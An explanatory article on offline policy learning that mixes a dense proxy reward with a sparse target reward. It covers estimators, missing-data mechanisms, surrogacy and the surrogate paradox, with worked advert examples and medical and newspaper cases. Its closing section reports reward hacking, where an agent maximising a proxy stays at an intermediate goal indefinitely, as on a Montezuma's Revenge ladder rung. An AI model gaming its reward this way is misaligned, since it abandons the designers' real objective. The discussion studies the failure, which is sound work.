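# Combining a Dense Proxy Reward with a Sparse Target Reward in Offline Policy Learning

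## Logged data, missing target rewards and noisy estimates

Offline policy learning means improving a decision rule from records of past decisions, without trying new decisions on live users or patients. Web companies use it to choose adverts and recommendations, and medical statisticians use closely related methods to derive treatment rules from patient records. Researchers also call it off-policy learning, because the rule being learned differs from the rule that produced the data.

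An online shop might show each visitor one of two adverts, A or B, to encourage purchases. For every visit, it logs what it knew about the visitor, which advert it showed and whether the visitor clicked. Purchases are harder to record because many happen days later or on another device, so the shop may know the purchase outcome of only one visit in five. It could learn from those visits alone and accept a noisy estimate. It could learn from the clicks, which it records for every visit, and risk favouring an advert that attracts clicks but few purchases. Or it could combine the two, and would then have to decide how much weight to give the clicks.

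### Policies and their value

The context $x$ is what the shop knows before a decision, and the action $a$ is the advert it then shows. A policy $\pi(a\mid x)$ gives the probability of each action in each context. The logging policy $\pi_0$ is the old rule that produced the log. The target reward $r$ is a purchase, the outcome the shop wants the policy to increase. The proxy reward $s$ is a click, also called a secondary reward, a surrogate or a short-term reward.

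The value of a policy is the average target reward it would earn if the shop deployed it:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big],\qquad q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a].$$

Suppose the shop cannot tell visitors apart, so there is a single context, and A leads to a purchase on 10% of visits and B on 14%. Showing the two equally often has a value of 0.12, and always showing B has a value of 0.14.

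The shop does not know those rates, and its log has a gap even when every purchase outcome is present. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, treat the setting as a contextual bandit: a reward arrives for the action taken, and nothing arrives for the actions not taken. If the new policy would have shown B to a visitor who in fact saw A, the log has no outcome for that choice. One way round this is to fit a model $\hat q(x,a)$ of the reward and average its predictions, which works as well as the model does. The other way reweights the log with the importance weight

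$$w(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)},$$

the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. If the shop showed each advert half the time and wants to evaluate a policy that always shows B, every B record gets a weight of 2 and every A record a weight of 0. The average of $w\,r$ over the whole log is then 0.14 in expectation, as it should be.

### The policy gradient and two ways to estimate it

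Evaluating policies one at a time is no use when there are millions of them, so most methods give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$ and improve them in small steps. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise the value. Because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, it is itself an average over the policy's own actions:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[q(x,a)\,g_\theta(x,a)\big],\qquad g_\theta(x,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

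The factor $g_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a$ more likely, and $q$ scales the change. With two adverts, a single parameter $\theta$ is enough. The probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and starts at one half. Then $g$ is $+\tfrac12$ for B and $-\tfrac12$ for A, and the gradient is $\tfrac12(0.14)(\tfrac12)-\tfrac12(0.10)(\tfrac12)=0.01$, which is positive, so the policy should show B more often.

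The inverse propensity score (IPS) estimator applies importance weights to this average:

$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,r_i\,g_i.$$

Here $w_i$ and $g_i$ are the values of $w$ and $g_\theta$ at the context and logged action of record $i$. Each record moves the policy towards its logged action in proportion to the reward. The weight corrects for the difference in how often the old policy $\pi_0$ and the new policy $\pi_\theta$ choose that action. The estimator is unbiased because $\pi_0$ cancels in expectation, $\sum_a \pi_0\cdot(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)\cdot q\,g=\sum_a\pi_\theta\,q\,g$, and it doesn't require a model of the reward.

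The doubly robust (DR) estimator uses a reward model as well:

$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat q(x_i,a)\,g_\theta(x_i,a)\big]+w_i\,g_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the gradient we would get if the reward model were correct, computed over all actions, including those not taken in that logged instance. The second term reweights the model's error on the logged action so that, on average, it cancels the error in the first term. Setting $\hat q=0$ gives IPS. Dudík and colleagues show that, when the reward model is fitted on separate data, the estimator is unbiased if either the reward model or the estimate of the logging probabilities is accurate, which is why it is called doubly robust. A shop that stored its own logging probabilities meets the second condition, so an inaccurate $\hat q$ can increase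 the variance but does not bias the estimate.

How much a good $\hat q$ reduces variance depends on the reward. The noise in IPS comes from $r$, while the noise in DR comes from $r-\hat q$. The reduction is large for ratings that cluster around four stars but small for rare yes-or-no purchases. In the two-advert case, the mean square of $r$ is 0.12, and with a perfect model the mean square of $r-\hat q$ is still about 0.105.

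Both estimators usually assume full support, meaning $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ for every context and action, though Dudík and colleagues require this only where the new policy puts some probability. If the logging policy never showed B to some group of visitors, the log has no record of B for that group, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data. IPS then silently omits the term $\pi_\theta(B\mid x)\,q(x,B)\,g_\theta(x,B)$, and DR replaces it with the model's uncorrected estimate.

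A milder form of the same problem arises when the logging probability of an action is positive but small. If the shop had shown B on only 5% of visits, a policy that always shows B would give each of those records a weight of 20, and a few lucky purchases could swing the estimate. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, prove that the variance of a record's DR score scales with one over the logging probability of the action the new policy prescribes. In their toy case with 1,000 sampled individuals and two candidate policies, where the log covers the better policy well but has few records of the worse one's actions, the learner picks the worse policy 36.5% of the time. The problem grows with the number of actions. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, considers catalogues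 of thousands or millions of items, where the logging probability of any one item is tiny.

### When most target rewards are missing

So far every record has had its target reward. To describe a log with gaps, Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, who also propose a method called HyPeR that mixes the gradients of the two rewards, add an indicator $o$. It equals 1 if the log contains the record's target reward and 0 if not. The observation probability is $p(x)=P(o=1\mid x)$. The target-only estimators, which they call r-IPS and r-DR, keep the records with $o=1$ and divide by $p$:

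$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{r-IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{o_i}{p(x_i)}\,w_i\,r_i\,g_i,$$

$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{r-DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{o_i}{p(x_i)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat q(x_i,a)\,g_\theta(x_i,a)\big]+w_i\,g_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

The factor $o/p$ averages to 1, so the division lets each surviving record stand in for the ones that dropped out, and both estimators stay unbiased. The cost shows up in the variance. Write $Z=w\,r\,g$ for one record's contribution (one coordinate of it) and take $p$ to be constant. Since $o^2=o$, the mean square of $oZ/p$ is $p\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2]/p^2$, and so

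$$\operatorname{Var}\!\Big(\frac{o}{p}Z\Big)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}{p}-\mathbb{E}[Z]^2,$$

against $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]-\mathbb{E}[Z]^2$ for a complete log. When rewards are rare the last term hardly matters, and the variance grows by a factor of about $1/p$.

In the two-advert case, at the starting policy, $Z$ is $\pm\tfrac12$ for a purchase and 0 otherwise, so $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]=0.03$ and $\mathbb{E}[Z]=0.01$. With 1,000 complete records, the standard error of the estimated gradient is 0.0055, about half of the true gradient of 0.01. If only a fifth of the records have purchase outcomes, the standard error rises to 0.0122, which is larger than the true gradient. An r-DR estimator with a perfect reward model reduces it slightly, to 0.0115.

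When $p$ is the same everywhere, dividing by it only corrects the scale, and the estimate loses precision because 800 records contribute nothing. In their conference slides, Takehi and colleagues attribute the high variance to this shortage of usable data. When $p$ varies, the division also adds variance. If the shop sees only 2% of outcomes in some context, each record there with an observed target has its importance weight multiplied by 50. r-DR also needlessly discards the model term for records without a target, even though computing that term requires only the context.

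### Why targets go missing

In advertising, target rewards are most often missing because they arrive late. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, analysed public logs from the advertising company Criteo. In these logs, 4.9% of advert impressions led to a conversion (a purchase or another action the advertiser wants). Of the conversions within twelve days, 45.6% came in the first day and 12.6% after the eighth. A shop that trained on yesterday's visits would miss more than half of the purchases those visits eventually produce.

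Because purchases can be delayed, the shop learns of a purchase when it happens but can be sure of a non-purchase only when the waiting period ends. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which studies adverts at the video company Kuaishou with a 30-day window, expresses the conversion rate after a short wait as the eventual rate multiplied by the share of conversions that have arrived by then. From early data alone, an advert that sells slowly looks the same as one that sells badly. If 80% of A's purchases came within a day and only half of B's did, the first-day rates would be 0.08 and 0.07, and A would look better. The safe rule is to set $o=1$ only once the full window has closed, even if a purchase came earlier. Then $o$ depends on the age of the record, but the newest records, which best reflect current visitors, drop out.

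Censoring means that follow-up stops before the outcome arrives. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of intensive-care records of sepsis patients. Patients who died had shorter records and, on average, worse organ-failure scores than survivors. An analyst who ignores this link between record length and scores can underestimate a treatment's effect on those scores.

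Targets can also be missing because the outcome can happen only after earlier steps. A viewer rates a film only after choosing to watch it, and a shopper usually buys only after a click. Tejera Vicente and colleagues found no conversion without a click in any of their Criteo training sets. In the private company data they also studied, however, customers could convert without clicking on the advert, so this dependence needs to be checked for each log. Where conversion does require a click, a visit without one has a known target of zero, whereas the rating of a film nobody has rated is unknown.

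The last cause is that people skip the question. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), 537 of 8,880 customer-service sessions had a completed survey. Scores predicted from the transcripts averaged 3.62 for sessions with a survey and 2.91 for those without. Satisfied customers seem to answer more often, but the researchers could check the predicted scores only against customers who answered.

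### What the observation probability may depend on

r-IPS and r-DR divide by $p(x)$, which is correct if, within a context, seeing the target has nothing to do with the action, the proxy or the target itself. A shop that follows up a random fifth of its visits meets this condition. So does one that follows up regular customers more often than new ones, as long as the context records who is a regular.

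The condition fails when the chance of seeing the target depends on the action. Suppose the shop sees purchase outcomes for 30% of A's records and 10% of B's, which is still 20% overall. Dividing by 0.2 changes A's purchase rate from 0.10 to $0.10\times0.3/0.2=0.15$ and B's from 0.14 to $0.14\times0.1/0.2=0.07$. This reverses the ranking, and more data only makes the shop more confident in the wrong answer. Dividing each observed outcome by its own probability of being observed, 0.3 for A or 0.1 for B, corrects the error.

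Whether the target reward is observed can also depend on the proxy. Suppose half of A's viewers click and 40% of B's do, and the shop keeps purchase outcomes only for visitors who clicked. Averaging over those records gives purchase rates per click of 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, a gap of 0.15, while the true gap per visit is 0.04. In general, the analyst can divide by $p(x,a,s)$, the observation probability given context, action and proxy, instead of $p(x)$, provided that it is above zero everywhere. Here it is zero for every visit without a click, so reweighting can't correct the estimate. The shop has to record a target reward of zero for those visits, since visitors who didn't click bought nothing.

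In the formulas of Takehi and colleagues' framework, $o$ depends only on the context. But one of their motivating examples is a shop that sees conversions only for products the user clicked, and clicks depend on which product the shop showed. Their unbiasedness result holds under the assumption that $o$ depends only on the context, which a given log may not satisfy.

The hardest case is when whether a target is missing depends on its value, even among records with the same context, action and proxy. Statisticians call this missingness nonignorable, or missing not at random. Missingness is ignorable when the recorded variables fully explain it. Wang and colleagues show that standard value estimates remain unbiased under ignorable missingness but can be biased under nonignorable missingness. They describe a film service whose users rate only films they enjoyed. If every recorded rating is five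 stars, comedy and horror look equally popular, and the ratings don't help the service choose between them. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives a marketing example in which large purchases are the most likely to be missing from the log, because they tend to involve several devices or a manual review, while non-purchases are always recorded.

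An analyst cannot tell from the observed data alone which kind of missingness is present. As Wang and colleagues point out, the analyst has to argue for one kind from knowledge of how the data came about. Corrections for nonignorable missingness require an extra variable that is related to the reward but has no direct link to whether the reward is missing. Wei and colleagues use the next state in a sequence of decisions, such as a patient's later lab results. A log of single decisions has no next state, so the shop would have to find another variable and argue that it meets both conditions.

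### A worked example: two adverts and 1,000 records

The example has one context, and the shop has logged 500 records for each of adverts A and B. It knows the purchase outcome for a random 20% of records, about 100 per advert. Purchases happen only after clicks, and the shop sees every click. The two versions of the example have the same purchase rates but different click rates. The advert that sells more gets fewer clicks than the other in CLICKBAIT and more in ALIGNED.

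| | Advert A | Advert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase rate per visit | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Click rate, CLICKBAIT | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Purchases per click, CLICKBAIT | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Click rate, ALIGNED | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Purchases per click, ALIGNED | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The simplest target-only method compares the average number of purchases among the 100 known outcomes for each advert and picks the higher. The expected difference is 0.04 in favour of B. Its standard error is

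$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{100}+\frac{0.14\times0.86}{100}}\approx0.046.$$

The true difference is about 0.87 standard errors, so under a normal approximation the shop picks B about 81% of the time. This agrees with the gradient calculation, because at the starting policy the gradient is a quarter of the difference in purchase rates, and the r-DR standard error of 0.0115 is a quarter of 0.046.

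If the shop saw all 1,000 purchase outcomes, the standard error would fall to about 0.021 and it would pick B about 97% of the time. If it still saw only a fifth of outcomes, it would need roughly 3,600 records to reach 95%. Picking B 81% of the time gives an average policy value of about 0.132, compared with 0.12 for choosing at random and 0.14 for always picking B. None of these figures depend on the click rates, so target-only learning does equally well in CLICKBAIT and ALIGNED.

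## Learning from the proxy alone: less noise, and bias from mismatch

The shop in the worked example picks the better advert about 81% of the time using its 200 known purchase outcomes. The simplest way to use its 1,000 click records is to ignore purchases and learn the policy that gets the most clicks.

### The proxy-only estimators

A log can hold several proxies for one record: whether the visitor clicked, how long they stayed, whether they came back the next day. Takehi and colleagues reduce them to a single number $F(s)$, such as a weighted average, designed to imitate the target reward. Putting $F(s)$ in place of $r$ in the IPS gradient gives s-IPS,

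$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{s-IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,F(s_i)\,g_i,$$

and the same substitution in the doubly robust gradient gives s-DR,

$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{s-DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat m(x_i,a)\,g_\theta(x_i,a)\big]+w_i\,g_i\,\big(F(s_i)-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\hat m(x,a)$ is a prediction of $F(s)$ from the context and action.

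Neither formula contains the indicator $o$ or the observation probability $p$. Every record contributes, so the variance no longer depends on how many targets are missing. The reason they are missing doesn't matter either, because the estimators never use the targets. But the estimators depend entirely on $F$, and Takehi and colleagues say the right way to build it is unknown. In their experiment on logs from a short-video platform, the target is the watching time divided by the video's length, and $F(s)$ records only whether that ratio reached two.

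### Where the bias comes from

Write $m(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[F(s)\mid x,a]$ for the expected value of the stand-in reward. The cancellation that makes IPS unbiased for the target works for any reward, so with full support and known logging probabilities the average of s-IPS or s-DR is exactly $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}[m\,g_\theta]$. The true gradient has $q$ in place of $m$. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

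$$\text{Bias}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\big(m(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\,g_\theta(x,a)\big].$$

The number of records $n$ does not appear. A longer log shrinks the noise and leaves the bias where it was.

Some errors in $F$ do no harm. The probabilities of the actions always sum to one, so within any context the policy's average of $g_\theta$ is zero:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,g_\theta(x,a)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

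The bias is therefore zero if $m(x,a)-q(x,a)=c(x)$, an offset that depends only on the context. For example, weekend visitors might click on everything more often without buying more. Clicks would then overstate weekend purchases by the same amount for both adverts, so the difference between A and B would not change. $F$ also doesn't have to be on the same scale as the target. If $m=kq+c(x)$ for some positive constant $k$, the expected gradient is $k$ times the true one, so its direction is correct and adjusting the step size compensates for its length.

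The constant $k$ must be the same in every context unless the policy can choose freely in each one. Suppose a shop must show phone and desktop users the same advert, and clicks exaggerate the difference between adverts tenfold for phone users but not at all for desktop users. Choosing the advert by clicks would then give phone users ten times the weight they should have.

Error biases the policy when it varies between actions in the same context. If $F$ overestimates A by more than it overestimates B, the extra term pushes the policy towards A at every step.

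### Choosing between the two adverts by clicks

At the starting policy, the true gradient is 0.01. In ALIGNED, the click gradient is $\tfrac12(0.50)(\tfrac12)-\tfrac12(0.40)(\tfrac12)=0.025$, so its bias is 0.015, which is larger than the true gradient. This bias is harmless because each advert's click rate equals 0.15 plus 2.5 times its purchase rate, which makes the click gradient 2.5 times the true gradient. In CLICKBAIT, the click rate equals 0.75 minus 2.5 times the purchase rate, so the click gradient is $-0.025$ and the policy moves towards the advert that sells less.

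With 500 click outcomes per advert, the difference in click rates is 0.10 and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{500}+\frac{0.40\times0.60}{500}}\approx0.031.$$

The difference is 3.2 standard errors, so a shop that compares click rates picks the advert with more clicks over 99.9% of the time. In ALIGNED that advert is B, the better one, and in CLICKBAIT it is A. The table gives the probability of picking B for logs of three sizes, using the same normal approximation and assuming the shop still sees a fifth of purchase outcomes.

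| Records in the log | Comparing purchases | Comparing clicks, ALIGNED | Comparing clicks, CLICKBAIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 65% | 92% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 81% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 97% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Clicks help in ALIGNED because there are five times as many of them and because the adverts differ more in clicks than in purchases. With 200 click outcomes, the answer is right 92% of the time, compared with 81% for 200 purchase outcomes.

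In CLICKBAIT, learning from the proxy alone does least badly with the smallest log, because noise occasionally leads the shop to choose a better policy than the one the proxy favors. At 1,000 records, the chosen policy has an average value of about 0.10, compared with 0.12 for choosing at random and 0.132 for using purchases alone. In ALIGNED, the average is about 0.14, the best possible. The effect is milder in the simulations of Takehi and colleagues, where the proxies partly match the target. As the log grows, s-IPS and s-DR perform worse relative to the methods that use the target.

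### Surrogacy, and how a direct effect breaks it

A condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 guarantees that a proxy can stand in for the target. In the notation used here, surrogacy requires

$$r\perp a\mid x,s.$$

Among visitors with the same context who behaved the same way towards the advert, knowing which advert they saw must not help to predict who buys. If that holds, the right stand-in is the expected target given the context and proxy, $\mu(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,s]$. Its average for any action is

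$$\sum_s P(s\mid x,a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,s]=\sum_s P(s\mid x,a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a,s]=q(x,a).$$

Surrogacy justifies the first equality, and the second is ordinary averaging. So $m=q$, and the bias is zero for every policy.

A direct effect is an influence of the action on the target that does not pass through the proxy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise adult earnings partly through non-cognitive skills that test scores do not fully capture. In the advert case, A might promise a discount that the product page does not honour, so that its visitors click and then leave. The CLICKBAIT gap in purchase rates splits into a part due to clicks and a part due to what happens after them:

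$$0.14-0.10=\underbrace{(0.40-0.50)\times0.20}_{-0.02}+\underbrace{0.40\times(0.35-0.20)}_{+0.06}.$$

Clicks carry information about the first part only, and it has the wrong sign.

ALIGNED violates surrogacy as well, since its adverts lead to 0.25 and 0.28 purchases per click. The same split gives $0.025+0.015$. Here the direct effect adds to the effect of the clicks, so the ranking is safe even though the size of the gap is not. Surrogacy is therefore more than policy learning needs. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, replace it with a weaker assumption they call sign preservation: for each context and each pair of actions, the stand-in reward has to favour the same action as the target. When it fails, the loss is

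$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[q(x,a^*(x))-q(x,\tilde a(x))\big],$$

where $a^*$ is the best action by the target and $\tilde a$ the best by the stand-in. Contexts where the two agree contribute nothing. A small bias can reverse the ranking only where the actions are nearly equal, and there a mistake costs little. The expensive errors come from biases as large as the real differences between actions, as in CLICKBAIT.

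Takehi and colleagues' claim that we cannot test whether $F$ describes the target accurately seems too strong for a log in which some records have both rewards. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy is testable when the action, the proxy and the target are all observed for the same units, but not when one dataset lacks the target and the other lacks the action. The shop, however, has few records with both rewards. In CLICKBAIT it would see purchase outcomes for about 50 clicks on A and 40 on B. The difference of 0.15 in purchases per click has a standard error of 0.094, so a test at the 5% level would detect it only about a third of the time.

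### The surrogate paradox

CLICKBAIT can also arise when the adverts have no direct effect on purchases. Suppose 20% of visitors are keen and buy whenever they click, while the other 80% never buy. Half of each group click on A, while 70% of the keen visitors and 32.5% of the rest click on B. A then has a click rate of 50% and a purchase rate of 10%, and B has 40% and 14%, the same as in the CLICKBAIT columns. The adverts affect purchases only through clicks, and a click never makes a purchase less likely, yet switching from B to A raises clicks and lowers sales.

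A treatment can have a negative effect on the true outcome even when it has a positive effect on a surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur with surrogates that satisfy any of three formal definitions then in use. The signs of the two separate effects are not enough to predict the sign of the overall effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) restates the result for average causal effects and proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and that an analyst can check from observed data.

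Surrogacy fails here because keenness, which is hidden, affects both who clicks and who buys. If the shop recorded keenness as part of the context, surrogacy would hold, since the visitors who buy after clicking are exactly the keen ones. Recording more context can therefore fix a proxy that would otherwise fail.

The paradox can also arise from how an analyst summarises the proxy. An advert that keeps a few visitors on the site for an hour may raise the average visit length while reducing the number who stay the two minutes needed to make a purchase. If surrogacy holds, using $\mu(x,s)$ avoids this error because it converts each visit length into expected purchases before averaging.

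The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People with abnormal heartbeats from the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, died of cardiac causes more often than others. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, evidence that some drugs suppressed those beats led to their approval. CAST tested whether suppressing the beats (the proxy) after a heart attack would reduce sudden death (the target). It enrolled only patients in whom encainide, flecainide or moricizine could suppress the abnormal beats, and randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo.

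The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide early because too many patients on them were dying. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. There were 17 deaths from other cardiac causes on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and 3 and 5 from non-cardiac causes.

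The investigators did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, so CAST does not show whether a direct effect was responsible. The trial also fits the paradox only loosely, because abnormal beats were known only to be associated with death. Suppressing them might have had no effect on survival even with a harmless drug.

A direct toxic effect would be enough to explain such a result, but toxicity does not always make a proxy useless. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes a risk of lethal toxicity that is independent of the surrogate from one that grows in proportion to the benefit. If the risk is independent, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a larger improvement in survival, but if it is proportional, the improvement may bring no survival benefit. In the gradient formula, toxicity that is equal for all the drugs being compared cancels like any other offset,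 but not when one option is to give no drug, as in CAST.

### How often the ranking reverses in practice

CAST is famous partly because it is extreme, and evidence from online platforms is more reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a product change rarely has short-run and long-run effects of opposite signs. The paper also cites a review of 200 Netflix experiments, in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Much of this evidence uses an early reading of the same measure as the proxy, such as activity now for activity later, which is an easier case than using clicks as a proxy for purchases.

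The exceptions are concentrated in changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite change and demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. In either experiment, a policy trained on the first month of data would have favored the ranking that led to less use later.

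There are reasons not to rely on the 95% figure. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that teams tend to end clearly bad experiments early, so the long-run effects of those experiments are never recorded. Optimising a proxy can also break a relationship that held in past data. One participant described a platform that finds users active on day 7 are often active on day 60, and so starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Offline policy learning faces the same risk, because searching many policies for the highest proxy reward will favour actions whose proxy most overstates the target.

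### The surrogate index and a newspaper's discounts

An analyst can use past data to decide how to combine several proxies, instead of picking one. Athey and colleagues call the result a surrogate index. It is the function $\mu(x,s)$ above. The analyst fits it on a dataset that contains both the proxies and the target, then uses it to predict the target wherever it is missing. In a linear model, the analyst would estimate a school programme's effect on later graduation by multiplying its effects on maths and reading scores by the coefficients from a regression of graduation on those scores, then adding the products.

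Their result rests on three assumptions. Within each context, the choice of action must be unrelated to the outcomes each action would produce, which randomisation ensures. Surrogacy must hold. The relation between proxies and target must also be the same in the dataset that supplies the index as in the dataset that uses it. They call this comparability.

They tried the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term outcomes for one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments for three others (Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego). They used the three sites to build the index and Riverside to estimate the treatment effect on the early outcomes that make it up. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on average employment over the nine years,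 and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the long-term data. The index estimate is more precise because it leaves out variation in later employment that the early outcomes cannot predict.

Yang and colleagues extended the index from estimating effects to learning a policy. *The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount to maximise revenue over three years, without waiting three years for the answer. The researchers predicted three-year revenue from each subscriber's first six months of payments and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. They fitted the prediction model on subscribers from 2015 to 2018.

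Their first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. Of these, 806 had their weekly price cut from \$6.93 to \$4.99 for eight weeks. They were chosen at random, with higher probabilities for those who seemed likely to cancel. Doubly robust learning on the predicted revenue produced a policy that would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. Compared with offering no discounts, this policy would earn an estimated \$40 more per subscriber over three years, with a 95% interval from \$10 to \$75. A second experiment in July 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers and six different offers, gave an estimate of \$30, with an interval from \$12 to \$50. The estimated gains across the subscribers in both experiments total \$4–5 million.

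Those estimates used revenue predicted by the index, so they can't confirm that the index is right. Once 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment were available, the researchers repeated the analysis with 18-month revenue as the target and scored each policy on what subscribers had paid. Policies learned from an index built on two to six months of data beat the status quo, but policies learned directly from short-term revenue did not detectably beat it. One likely reason is that a discount costs the newspaper up to \$15.52 immediately, while any gain from keeping the subscriber comes later, so short-term revenue understates the value of giving a discount but not the value of giving none. An index built on only the first month, which ended before the discount did, also failed.

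The six-month index policy earned \$8 less per subscriber than a policy learned from the actual 18-month revenue, with an interval from \$24 less to \$5 more. The two policies gave the same treatment to 72% of subscribers. The results are good evidence that the index beats a crude proxy, but rather weak evidence that it matches the true target. Sigerson and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the newspaper study, note that the second comparison has low statistical power.

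They are also wary of indices fitted on observational data in general. People with more free time use a platform more this week and also more next year, so past data can show a strong link between the two even if increasing this week's use would not increase next year's. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, many observational methods gave biased estimates of long-term effects, some with the wrong sign. But two organisations at the workshop reported that their observational indices led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term outcomes did.

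An index can give a narrow confidence interval around a wrong estimate. If the shop fits one on its logged purchases, ignoring which advert each visitor saw, it will find about 0.24 purchases for every 0.90 clicks, so a click counts for 0.267 of a purchase. In both versions of the example, the index then correctly predicts an average purchase rate of 0.12. It predicts that B leads by 0.027 in ALIGNED, which is too small but has the correct sign, and that B trails by 0.027 in CLICKBAIT. Taking the conversion factor as known, the 95% interval for B's lead in CLICKBAIT runs from $-0.043$ to $-0.010$, well below the true value of $+0.04$. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals account for sampling noise but not for the bias that arises when the assumptions fail.

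### When the agent can collect the proxy again and again

The advert problem ends after one decision. In a multi-step problem, each action also affects the situation for the next decision, and a policy can collect the same proxy reward repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a proxy reward that looks small can then do great damage. They study proxies that reward an instrumental goal, a step towards what the designer wants, as though it were valuable in itself.

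Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is $-1$ per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on. With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, its average reward is about 0.97 per step.

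Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is $M/20$, or 5, instead of $-1$. The policy that always moves on earns an average proxy reward of only 1.03, because the agent spends nearly all its time in the common state, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and earns a true reward of $-1$ per step, the worst average of any policy. With these numbers, a proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal, or 1% of the reward at the terminal goal, is enough to make the agent stay.

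Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this three-state problem. Their proxies mix a state's true reward with its long-run value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. For any positive lower bound on the share of long-run value, there are values of $M$ large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough that maximising the proxy gives an average true reward of $-1$. This happens because the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often and can easily remain in a state with high long-run value but low true reward.

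Such proxies arise naturally because designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning when the real reward is rare. They can also arise when a reward function is fitted to people's choices, since people comparing two courses of action tend to prefer the one with better prospects, and the fitted function can reflect those prospects. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an agent trained on a learned reward played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb past a ladder to fetch a key. The agent stayed on the top rung, collecting proxy reward indefinitely.

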